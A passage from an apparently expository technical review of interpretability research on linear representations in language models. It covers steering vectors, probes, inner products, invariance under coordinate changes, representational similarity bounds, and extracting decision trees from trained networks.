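In the four-word vocabulary, that inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which is the correct steering direction for gender. The estimate fails if we remove "reine", as might happen if the tokeniser split that word in two. The formula then gives a multiple of (2, −1), which changes the log-odds of "roi" over "king" half as much as it changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king".

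Equivalently, one can *whiten* the word vectors by subtracting their mean and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. The ordinary inner product of the whitened vectors is the causal inner product.

### What the tests on LLaMA-2 found

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B, most of them grammatical (such as "add" and "adding") or relations between languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. They averaged the vector differences for all pairs but one, and checked how well the remaining difference aligned with that average. For 26 concepts, the differences aligned much better than those between random words. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

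This is weaker than the theorem's condition, which requires the differences to be parallel. For thing⇒colour, which passed, the second word of every pair is a colour, so a general direction from nouns to colour words would produce some alignment even if it did not encode that ants are black.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product, but related concepts, such as the verb forms, were not. The effect of using the ordinary inner product instead depended on the model. In LLaMA-2 it gave similar but less clear results, while in Gemma-2B it did not capture the meaning of the concepts, though the causal inner product still did.

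The French⇒Spanish direction was computed only from word vectors, but it also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages when used as a probe on context vectors. The male⇒female direction did not separate them. These results are good evidence for the measurement theorem because the passages were not counterfactual pairs.

The intervention test used 15 contexts that call for the word "king". After "Long live the", a strong enough push towards female made "queen" the most likely word and removed "king" from the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king" barely changed. But adding a vector v to the context's final representation changes the log-odds between two words by the dot product of v with the difference of their word vectors. This change is the same in all 15 contexts, so the test doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the concept.

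### Why training might produce shared directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why a concept's word pairs might come to share a direction. In their model of text, each combination of binary concept values corresponds to a different next word. A context determines the values of some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender.

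The first reason is matching log-odds. Suppose the model assigns the same log-odds of female over male to every word pair in every context that leaves gender open. Then for each such context,

φ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = φ(x)·(γ(woman) − γ(man)).

The two differences are therefore equal, except possibly in directions orthogonal to all of these context vectors.

The assumption is strong. It holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text the odds of a female word vary with the subject. It also applies to words that the context rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the correct probabilities of "man" and "woman" are both zero in this model of text, so the training data give no information about their ratio.

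The second reason involves contexts that do settle gender. If a context requires a female word, the correct probability of "king" is zero, which softmax can only approach by making the gap in scores ever larger. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training. They take one female context vector f1 and one male context vector f0, write Δ for the difference within a word pair, and add up the following loss over all pairs:

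exp(−Δ·f1) + exp(Δ·f0).

If the context vectors stay fixed, training moves every Δ towards having a positive inner product with f1 and a negative one with f0. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to turn Δ towards the direction with the largest margin. That direction depends only on f1 and f0, so the Δs of all pairs converge to it. If training also changes the context vectors, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, f1 − f0 converges to this direction too. The reading and steering directions are then the same under the ordinary inner product.

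The result describes only the direction of the vectors. It sets no limit on their length, because the loss keeps falling as they grow, and it leaves out everything else a language model learns. Simulations suggest that the conclusion does not depend on such special conditions. Jiang and colleagues trained word and context vectors on generated data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. The average cosine similarity between vector differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, within each space and between the two. In LLaMA-2, matching context and word differences were also more similar than mismatched ones, but less similar than in the simulations.

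In the simulations, the representations of different concepts often became nearly orthogonal even when the concepts were statistically dependent in the data. Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that two concepts are independent.

### Would random vectors look the same?

Golechha and colleagues objected more broadly in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that whitening and high dimension make almost all vectors nearly orthogonal. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Whitening brings real word vectors closer to orthogonal. The paper shows similar plots for nonsense categories (one grouped "toaster" with "penguin") and for random, untrained word vectors.

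Their main target was Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the framework to categories that have no opposite, such as "animal". If a vector raises the probability of animal words without favouring one animal over another, every animal word must have the same inner product with it. This makes it possible to give the vector a meaningful length as well as a direction. Park and colleagues then prove that the vector for a parent category is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent, for example

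animal · (mammal − animal) = 0.

High dimension alone does not produce this relation. If the vectors for animal and mammal were unrelated orthogonal unit vectors, the inner product above would be −1 and the cosine similarity −0.71. In Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues found that the similarity was close to zero for real parents but far from zero when they replaced the parent with a random category.

A better explanation for the critics' results is that a child category's words are a subset of its parent's. In Golechha and colleagues' example, six words have orthogonal vectors of length 1. Three of them, a, b and c, are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant". The researchers use a + b + c as the vector for blegg, which gives −2 in the relation above, not the 0 they report. But the theory's rule for lengths requires (a + b + c)/3, which gives 0, so the relation holds even though blegg is a meaningless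 category.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. Shuffling the word vectors among the words destroys their meaning but keeps each child category's words a subset of its parent's. The shuffled vectors still gave orthogonality. The researchers then estimated each category's vector from its own random sample of 70% of its words, so that a child category's words were no longer all among its parent's. The similarity stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

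This shows that meaning contributes something, but the control is weak because about 70% of the child's sampled words are still in the parent's sample. If we average orthogonal word vectors, and the child category is a third the size of its parent, this overlap gives a similarity of about −0.19, compared with −0.5 if the samples shared no words. Disjoint samples would therefore make a much stricter test.

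Another of the new baselines is more convincing. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, where 1 means a perfect member and 0 a non-member. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also scored near 0. So Gemma-2B's word vectors encode these categories linearly, whether or not the orthogonality claim holds. The near-orthogonality of most of the 27 earlier concepts is still weak evidence, because random directions would also be nearly orthogonal.

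The parent–child relation also did not appear in a different representation map. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the same kind of estimate to two R1-Qwen models' activations on texts about mathematical structures. The similarity was −0.67 to −0.68 for real parents and −0.70 for random ones. The theorem is about word vectors at the output, so this result does not contradict it, but it is a reason not to expect the relation in other representation maps.

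### Concepts without word pairs

A single word pair can stand for several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. For other concepts, such as truthfulness, no word pair exists. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) therefore uses pairs of prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one.

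One method estimates a concept's direction from pairs of prompts. It subtracts the activations for one prompt in each pair from those for the other and rescales each difference to length 1. If the rescaled differences are assumed to scatter symmetrically around the concept's true direction, the most likely direction is their sum. Length can be measured in the ordinary way or in the way implied by whitening.

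In the LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both choices gave almost the same direction as the plain average difference that many researchers already use. Nguyen and Leng found that the word vectors in these models vary about equally in most directions, so whitening changes little. The result may not hold for models such as Gemma-2B, where the choice of inner product mattered more.

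In a test of choosing true answers over tempting false ones, their direction averaged 62.3% accuracy across three models. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, reached 60.7%.

The method works at any layer, but the theorems don't apply to it. Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a unit vector, so their framework assumes linearity. The definition doesn't guarantee that adding the vector leaves other concepts unchanged.

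### Why adding a probe vector can disturb other words

Even at the output layer, the guarantee for steering vectors covers the log-odds between chosen words, not their probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend", and we want to steer it towards the female concept. Ideally, steering would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

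Let the word vectors be (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". The probe for gender is then (1, 0). Adding t times this probe to the context vector multiplies the probability of "father" by exp(−t) and that of "mother" by exp(t), and softmax then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows where "father" and "mother" become equally likely.

| | father | mother | friend |
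|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Adding the probe to the context vector | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Dual steering | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues call the first method Euclidean steering. The probe doesn't change the score of "friend", but the probability of "friend" still rises because "father" loses more probability than "mother" gains.

Dual steering adds the probe to a different vector, the average of all word vectors weighted by their current probabilities. In the example, this average is

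(P(mother) − P(father), P(friend)).

Adding a multiple of (1, 0) changes only the first entry, so "friend" stays at exactly 0.40. The method then finds the context vector that produces the new average.

The theorem is that, among all context vectors that give the probe a chosen reading, dual steering finds the one whose predicted probabilities differ least from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The proof uses the gradient of this divergence with respect to the context vector, which is the new average word vector minus the old one. At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that leaves the reading unchanged, so it is parallel to the probe.

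Suppose the reading fully determines the probability of female over male, and this probability is the same for every pair, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt". All the candidates then agree on gender, so minimising the total change also minimises the change in the other concepts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real probes may not meet these conditions.

In practice, dual steering takes many small steps. Each step multiplies the probe by the inverse of a covariance matrix, as in the earlier formula for steering vectors, but this matrix weights words by their current probability instead of weighting the whole vocabulary equally. A single steering vector is therefore not enough, because the right direction depends on the context and changes from step to step.

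The steps can also get stuck if the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", because the covariance matrix then contains almost no variation towards "mother" and its inverse is unusable. Park and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, so the algorithm they run only approximates the one in the theorem.

Experiments compared dual steering with Euclidean steering on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. One test used a text beginning "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and tried to change the next verb from its base form to its third-person form. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering eventually did the same, but at intermediate steps it gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to".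 When Euclidean steering moved the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the top image at one stage showed a cat and a dog together.

Across the concepts tested, dual steering preserved the probabilities and ranking of words unrelated to the target concept better than Euclidean steering did. Its advantage in preserving probabilities often shrank when the probe was the average difference between context vectors with and without the concept. Euclidean steering does little damage when the total probability of the word pairs stays steady, and steering along this average difference tended to keep it steady, though it could still reorder the unrelated words.

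## Theory: what survives a change of coordinates

An invertible change of coordinates at a language model's output layer can leave every prediction the same, so two networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. If a claim about linear encoding holds in one network but fails in the other, it can't be a claim about the function they share.

### Probes and steering vectors transform differently

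Suppose one network has activations h at some point and a second has Ah + t there, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. Later weights in the second network undo the change, so both networks produce the same outputs. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out how this change affects the vectors that researchers extract.

A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so t cancels and v becomes Av. A probe w, with a constant term b, has to give the same reading as before:

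w′·(Ah + t) + b′ = w·h + b for every h.

This requires w′ = A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse, and b′ = b − w′·t. The inner product w·v, the amount by which adding v changes the reading, is the same in both networks.

A computer stores both probes and steering vectors as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works consistently in all coordinates, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. Any change of coordinates A whose first row is (1, 0) leaves the probe (1, 0) unchanged, so under a consistent rule A must also leave the matching steering vector unchanged. Only the zero vector stays the same under all such matrices.

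An inner product provides a conversion rule, and the causal inner product was designed to do this. The rule is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve that inner product.

### The XOR network in new coordinates

The XOR network's hidden vector is (h1, h2). Suppose that a second network adds a linear layer that turns it into (h1 − 2·h2, h2), so that

A = [1, −2; 0, 1] and A^(−T) = [1, 0; 2, 1],

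with a semicolon between rows. The new vector is simply (XOR, AND), and output weights of (1, 0) give the same output as before.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for XOR | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Steering vector for AND | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the two | 0.89 | 0 |
| Probe for XOR | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Length of that probe | 2.24 | 1 |
| Cosine between XOR's probe and steering vector | 0.45 | 1 |
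| τB for XOR | 5 | 1 |
| Largest error of the XOR probe | 0 | 0 |

A probe can read XOR exactly in both networks, but a probe of length at most 2 can do so only in the second. Rescaling the units separately cannot bring τB below 4, but mixing them brings it down to 1, the lowest possible value for a probe that has to output 1.

Adding the matching steering vector has the same effect in both networks. Researchers sometimes project out a steering vector instead, which means subtracting the activations' component along it, and the effect of this can differ between the networks. For the input (1, 1), the original hidden vector is (2, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which lowers the output from 0 to −2. In the new coordinates, the hidden vector for the same input is (0, 1), which has no component along (1, 0), so the output stays at 0. The results differ because projecting out a vector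 uses that same vector as the probe, and (1, 0) is the wrong probe for XOR in the original coordinates.

Yao and colleagues raise a related concern about work by Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added a vector in one intervention and projected out the same vector in another, then reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. The vector's length matters when it is added, but only its direction matters when it is projected out. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked, but argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either result supports.

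### Three groups of changes

A claim must hold under every change of coordinates that counts as only a change of description. Yao and colleagues consider three sets of coordinate changes, each contained in the one before, and all three allow adding a fixed vector t.

| Group | Matrix A | What it preserves, besides everything in the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix | Linear readability with a constant term, the rank of a set of vectors, whether one span contains another |
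| Similarity | A rotation or reflection, times a positive number | Cosines, right angles, which directions vary most |
| Isometry | A rotation or reflection | Lengths, distances, the size of an intervention |

In the table, cosines and lengths refer to differences between activations, because adding t changes the cosines and lengths of the activations themselves.

The norm bound τ belongs in the last row. Uniform scaling also leaves τB unchanged if t is zero. A non-zero t can make Boix-Adserà's condition fail altogether, because the condition allows no constant term.

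An analysis with several steps usually survives only the coordinate changes that every step survives. For example, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how well linear maps can match two sets of activations, and its result survives any affine change of coordinates. SVCCA, a popular variant, first discards low-variance directions. An affine change can alter which directions those are, and so change the result. Penalising the length of a probe's weight vector has a similar effect, because the penalty favours different probes in different coordinates.

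### Queries, keys and gradients

If a network's architecture allows a change of coordinates that leaves its function the same, a claim about the function has to still hold after that change. A researcher therefore can't just decide that only rotations matter. Yao and colleagues point out that the allowed changes depend on where in the network the researcher looks.

In the residual stream of many transformers, the coordinate changes that leave the model's function unchanged are mild. *ARO* (2026) describes how, in models that use RMSNorm (a common way of normalising activations), any rotation of the entire stream leaves the function unchanged if the weights that read from it and write to it rotate too. Rotations preserve cosines and lengths, so this symmetry is no objection to measuring them in the residual stream.

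Attention heads allow many more changes of coordinates. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can draw on. The inner product q·k is the score that determines how much the head draws on that token. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing q with Λq and k with Λ^(−T)k leaves every score unchanged.

Suppose we multiply the first entry of every query by 10 and divide the first entry of every key by 10. The orthogonal keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which have a cosine of −0.98, but the model's output doesn't change. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that we can also apply any invertible change of basis to the values, the vectors a head passes on, if the head's output weights undo it.

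Many models rotate pairs of entries in queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This limits the allowed changes of coordinates to rotating and scaling each pair separately. Different pairs can have different scales, so these changes can still alter the cosines between keys.

KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them, can therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues dispute that cosines between keys can explain what the model computes, not that KeyDiff works well. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the average of (q·(k1 − k2))² over the queries that occur. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it is the same in all coordinates.

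Gradients also depend on the choice of coordinates. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied an attention head's query weights by a number c and divided its key weights by c. The outputs stayed the same, but the gradient for the query weights was divided by c and the gradient for the key weights was multiplied by c. Kim proves that choosing a suitable c for each head can put the heads in any order of gradient size.

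This can matter in practice because engineers use gradients to decide which heads to remove. In the most extreme of 14 tests, Kim took two versions of a film-review classifier that made identical predictions and removed 22 heads from each. The two sets of removed heads differed in only four heads, but afterwards one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about the level of guessing.

Concepts that are linearly readable from the gradient map remain linearly readable after such a change of coordinates. The change multiplies every input's gradient by the same invertible matrix, so adjusting the probe's weights can compensate, although this may change the length of the weight vector.

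### Does it matter what other weights could have done?

Yao and colleagues consider the objection that a researcher may care only about the particular network that training produced. They agree that the cosine between two keys is a fact about that network, but argue that this makes it a fact about those specific weights and the training behind them. Anyone who claims that it holds beyond a single training run has to show that it is stable across runs and random seeds.

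Weight decay gives some reason to expect such stability. Among all versions of a head with the same attention scores, it favours one that is normally unique up to rotation. Rotations preserve cosines, so weight decay could in principle determine the cosines between keys. Kim also found that in eight public models, scaling factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the sizes of paired weights. The geometry of trained networks may therefore be much less arbitrary than the symmetry allows, but this is a claim about training and needs separate evidence.

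Further training can change a model's coordinates. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as 10 of the model's activations, a form that remains valid under affine changes of coordinates. They found that simple transformations of parts of the representation sometimes partly explain why probes transfer poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version. A probe can therefore fail after fine-tuning even though the concept is still linearly readable.

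### When equal predictions force a linear relation

Two networks with the same predictions might also have representations that differ in a non-linear way, so a concept could be linear in one and not in the other. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies when this can happen in the penultimate layer of a language model.

The simplest case, which they adapt from earlier work by Roeder and colleagues, assumes that both networks have d dimensions and that one of them meets a *diversity condition*. Its context vectors must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between its word vectors. Let φ and γ be the context and word vectors of the first network, and φ̃ and γ̃ those of the second. Equal predictions mean equal log-odds, so for any word y and a fixed reference word y0,

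φ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y0)) = φ̃(x)·(γ̃(y) − γ̃(y0)).

Choose d words whose differences from y0 are linearly independent in the first network, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L̃ be the corresponding matrix for the second network. Then Lᵀφ(x) = L̃ᵀφ̃(x), and therefore

φ(x) = Mφ̃(x), with M = L^(−T)L̃ᵀ.

A probe w on the first network gives the same readings as the probe Mᵀw on the second, so every concept is linearly readable in both or in neither. But M need not be a rotation, so the two probes can have very different lengths, and the theorem does not guarantee that τ is the same for both networks.

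Without the diversity condition, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the penultimate layer has three dimensions but the word vectors all have the same third entry. The third entry of the context vector then has no effect on the predictions, so one network could store the sentiment of the text there while another always stores 0. A probe for sentiment might work only on the first network. Marconato and colleagues prove that, in general, only the parts of the representation that affect predictions must be linearly related between equivalent networks. A linear property is common to all equivalent networks if it depends only on those parts. Their result also covers networks with different numbers of dimensions.

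Parts of the activations that don't affect predictions can also make steering vectors ambiguous within a single network. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that adding a direction that barely affects the output to a steering vector gives a different vector with about the same effect. In two language models, adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to a steering vector barely changed its measured effect. This is weak evidence that the ambiguity is large, because the test doesn't show whether the added vector was large enough to matter.

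Marconato and colleagues' theorem also requires the two networks to have the same vocabulary and to make exactly the same predictions for every text, but the predictions of separately trained models always differ at least slightly.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to identify what the shared representation contains. They assume that hidden, discrete concepts generate both the text and the next word. They prove that, under several conditions, the context vector is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts, given the text.

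One condition of the theorem is that learning which of certain words comes next barely changes the concepts' probabilities. This makes the error term small, but it may also shrink the part of the context vector that carries the concepts, because the matrix that multiplies the log-probabilities is built from those same small changes. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts account for most of the vector.

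Liu and colleagues also compared probes with difference vectors for the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' tests. They scaled all vectors to length 1 and found inner products close to 1 for matching concepts and lower for different ones. Because the vectors have length 1, these inner products are cosines, which the allowed changes of coordinates do not preserve. In the XOR example, the inner product of the probe and the steering vector is 1 in both coordinate systems, but the cosine is 0.45 in one and 1 in the other.

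### Nearly equal predictions

Trained models only ever agree approximately, so it matters whether models with similar predictions must also have representations that are nearly linearly related. The difference between predictions is usually measured by KL divergence, which ordinary training in effect minimises. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee a nearly linear relation between their representations.

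In their construction, each context vector points mainly towards one word vector. A second network rearranges the word vectors and moves each cluster of context vectors along with its word. The most likely word for each context stays the same, but the order of the less likely words changes, and no linear map relates the two sets of context vectors. Making all the word vectors longer pushes the probability of the top word towards 1 in both networks, so the KL divergence between them approaches 0. The context vectors do not change.

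In a simulation, lengthening the word vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the representations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional penultimate layers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The experiment shows that networks with almost equal losses can have different representations. It doesn't test the theorem directly, because the KL divergence was about 1.1, which isn't small.

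The 2025 paper also defines a stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If that distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2m), or about 0.0001 for 4,096 dimensions. The distance between the CIFAR-10 networks was 1.55. On small artificial tasks, wider networks had smaller distances between them and more similar representations.

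### Logit distance

A simpler distance gives more useful guarantees. A logit is the score that a model gives a word before softmax, and here each model's logits are shifted to average zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the squared logit distance D² as the average over inputs of the squared distance between the two models' lists of logits. They prove that

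mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(m·μ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the m directions in which they can vary. With m = 10, μ = 1 and D² = 1, the correlation must be at least 0.9. If μ is only 0.01, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

KL divergence lacks this property because it gives little weight to unlikely words. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, this adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence, even though the word's log-odds against a common word differ by almost 14 between the two models.

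A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives a word a probability below some p. The bound, for p below 1/3, is

D² ≤ (4·(log p)²/p)·KL.

With 50,000 words, p can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is about 23 million. With a KL divergence of 0.001, D² can then be as large as about 23,000.

Another theorem covers individual concepts. If a linear probe followed by softmax gives the exact probabilities of a concept's values in the first model, then some probe on the second model comes within a KL divergence of ½·a²·D² of those probabilities. Here a measures how strongly the first probe amplifies differences when we rewrite it as a probe on the logits. Unlike τ on the penultimate layer, a doesn't depend on the layer's coordinates, because models that compute the same function have the same centred logits.

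Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. Some students minimised the KL divergence, and others the absolute or squared difference between logits. The bird images in the table belong to 33 classes, and each image shows one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teachers learned both classes and attributes from labels, but the students saw only the teachers' class predictions.

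| | KL divergence | Absolute logit error | Squared logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation with teacher, artificial data | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Canonical correlation with teacher, CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Canonical correlation with teacher, birds | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy on bird classes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of linear probes for bird attributes | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

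The KL students classified the birds slightly better than the other students, but probes could hardly read the attributes from them. The same probes scored 0.92 on the teachers, and guessing scores 0.03. Even a canonical correlation of 0.99 did not fully preserve probe performance, and the logit students lost 17 to 20 percentage points.

The comparison probably makes KL divergence look worse than it is. On the artificial data and the birds, the students trained on logits ended up closer to their teachers even in KL divergence, so the KL students had minimised their own objective less well than the others, and part of the gap may come from this. Nielsen and colleagues don't report this problem for CIFAR-100, so it is likely the fairer test, and the gap there is smaller. They have not yet run the experiment on language models, whose large vocabularies fit the theory's assumptions better. But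 large vocabularies also contain many very unlikely words, and a student that matches all their logits may be copying noise.

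## Controlled experiments: recovering decision trees and graph algorithms from trained networks

Boix-Adserà uses distillation to turn a trained network into a decision tree rather than another network. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. A researcher who trains the network on a known tree can check the extracted tree against the original. The known tree also determines which intermediate functions to look for, whereas researchers usually have no list of the concepts a network uses.

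### From a tree to its target functions

A decision tree starts at its root by checking one binary input. The input's value determines which of two nodes comes next, and this repeats with other inputs until a leaf gives the output, 0 or 1. The depth of the tree is the largest number of checks on any path.

Take a tree of depth 2 that checks x1 first. If x1 is 1, the tree outputs x2, and otherwise it outputs x3. An input reaches a node only if it gives the right answer to every check on the way there, so each node corresponds to an AND (¬ means "not"):

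| Number of checks | Target functions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (every input reaches the root) |
| 1 | x1, ¬x1 |
| 2 | x1 AND x2, x1 AND ¬x2, ¬x1 AND x3, ¬x1 AND ¬x3 |

These seven functions are the tree's intermediate computations. Boix-Adserà assumes that each has an exact probe of length at most τ on the network's concatenated activations. The tree is unknown, so the algorithm has to find which ANDs belong to it.

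### The search

With 100 inputs, there are about 2.5 billion ANDs of up to five variables, which is too many to probe. The algorithm therefore builds them up one variable at a time:

1. Start with the empty AND, which always equals 1.
2. Fit a probe to each candidate on uniformly random inputs, and discard the candidate if no probe within the length limit has a low enough error.
3. Extend each survivor by every variable it does not yet contain, once as it is and once negated.
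4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates are as long as the tree is deep.

The search should not lose a true path, because the first part of a true path is also one of the tree's target functions and so has a short probe. The list also stays manageable, because the limit on how many ANDs one map can represent means that at most 2^(3i+4)·τ²·B² candidates with i variables survive, and each has fewer than 2d extensions, where d is the number of inputs. As explained earlier, the published lemma behind this limit needs a stricter error tolerance. Using 2^(−2i−5) instead of 2^(−i−3) in step 2 repairs the argument and makes the search only polynomially slower in 2^i.

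The second phase assembles the tree. For each surviving path S, the algorithm estimates v(S), the share of inputs that follow S and for which the network outputs 1, minus the share that follow S and for which it outputs 0. A leaf at the end of S should output 1 if v(S) is positive and 0 if it is negative, which adds |v(S)| to the tree's score. The total score equals the share of inputs on which the tree agrees with the network minus the share on which it disagrees.

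The algorithm finds the tree with the highest score using dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and reuses the answers. It computes the best subtree of each size at the end of each path, starting with the longest paths. The best subtree for a shorter path is either a single leaf or a check followed by two subtrees that the algorithm has already computed.

The XOR network shows how the search can fail on a network that works perfectly. A tree for XOR has to check one input and then the other, so x1 or x2 must be readable. Even if we add a constant to the hidden vector so that the empty AND passes, the best probe for x1 has a mean squared error of 1/8, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden vector. That is twice the published tolerance for one variable. The search therefore rejects x1, x2 and their negations, and never tests x1 AND x2, which the hidden layer encodes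 linearly.

The search would succeed with the gradient map with a constant added, if τ is large enough, because every function of the two inputs has an exact probe on that map. So whether this method can extract the tree depends on both the representation map and what the network computes.

### The guarantee

Boix-Adserà's Theorem 3.6 covers networks that compute a decision tree and meet the τ-bounded condition for its target functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a tree that disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Its running time depends on the distribution of those inputs:

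| Inputs | Running time is polynomial in |
|---|---|
| Any distribution | d, m, s, τ, B, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and 2^r |
| Uniform | d, m, s, τ, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ) |

Here m is the number of activations, s is the size of the tree, and r is its depth. For an arbitrary distribution, the number of samples the algorithm needs does not depend on m and grows only with the logarithm of τB.

The factor 2^r arises because the limit on surviving ANDs grows exponentially with their length. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the algorithm can avoid this factor by ignoring the deepest parts of the tree. Only a fraction 2^(−R) of inputs reach any given node at depth R, so cutting a tree of 1,000 nodes at depth 17 changes the output on less than 1% of inputs. Under another distribution, most inputs might reach the deepest leaves, and Boix-Adserà does not settle whether a different algorithm could then avoid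 the exponential dependence on depth.

The first phase fits its probes on uniform inputs, even if the researcher cares about another distribution. This makes the condition on the network demanding, because the probes have to predict the ANDs correctly on random combinations of inputs, including ones that may never occur in use.

The guarantee is also loose. With 100 inputs and τB = 5, it allows up to 328 million of the 2.4 billion possible five-variable candidates. With τB = 14, the limit is higher than the total number of such candidates. The theorem therefore does not imply that a search with far fewer probes will work, and only experiments can show whether it does.

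### Experiments on random trees

Boix-Adserà generated five random decision trees at each depth from 2 to 5, all with 100 binary inputs, and trained a 5-layer residual network (ResNet) on each. Each training set had 100,000 examples for depths 2 to 4 and a million for depth 5.

The implementation replaced the test in step 2 with a ranking. At each depth, it trained a probe for every candidate on 1,000 examples, measured its error on 10,000 others, and kept the k candidates with the lowest error. The table shows some of the results.

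| Depth | k | Agreement with the true tree, five runs | Average number of probes | Share of possible ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.87–1.00 | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00 | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.74–0.88 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00 | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69–0.81 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.94–1.00 | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.97–1.00 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

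At depth 5 with k = 1,000, four of the five extracted trees had an agreement of 1.00 and the fifth had 0.97. Each leaf of a complete depth-5 tree receives 1/32 of uniform inputs, or about 3%, so a single wrong leaf would reduce agreement to about 0.97.

Training must have made the true paths easier to read, because an untrained network has no information about which variables the tree will check, so a search on its activations would not favor the true paths. This is an advantage over many probing studies, where a probe may succeed just because the representation still contains the input.

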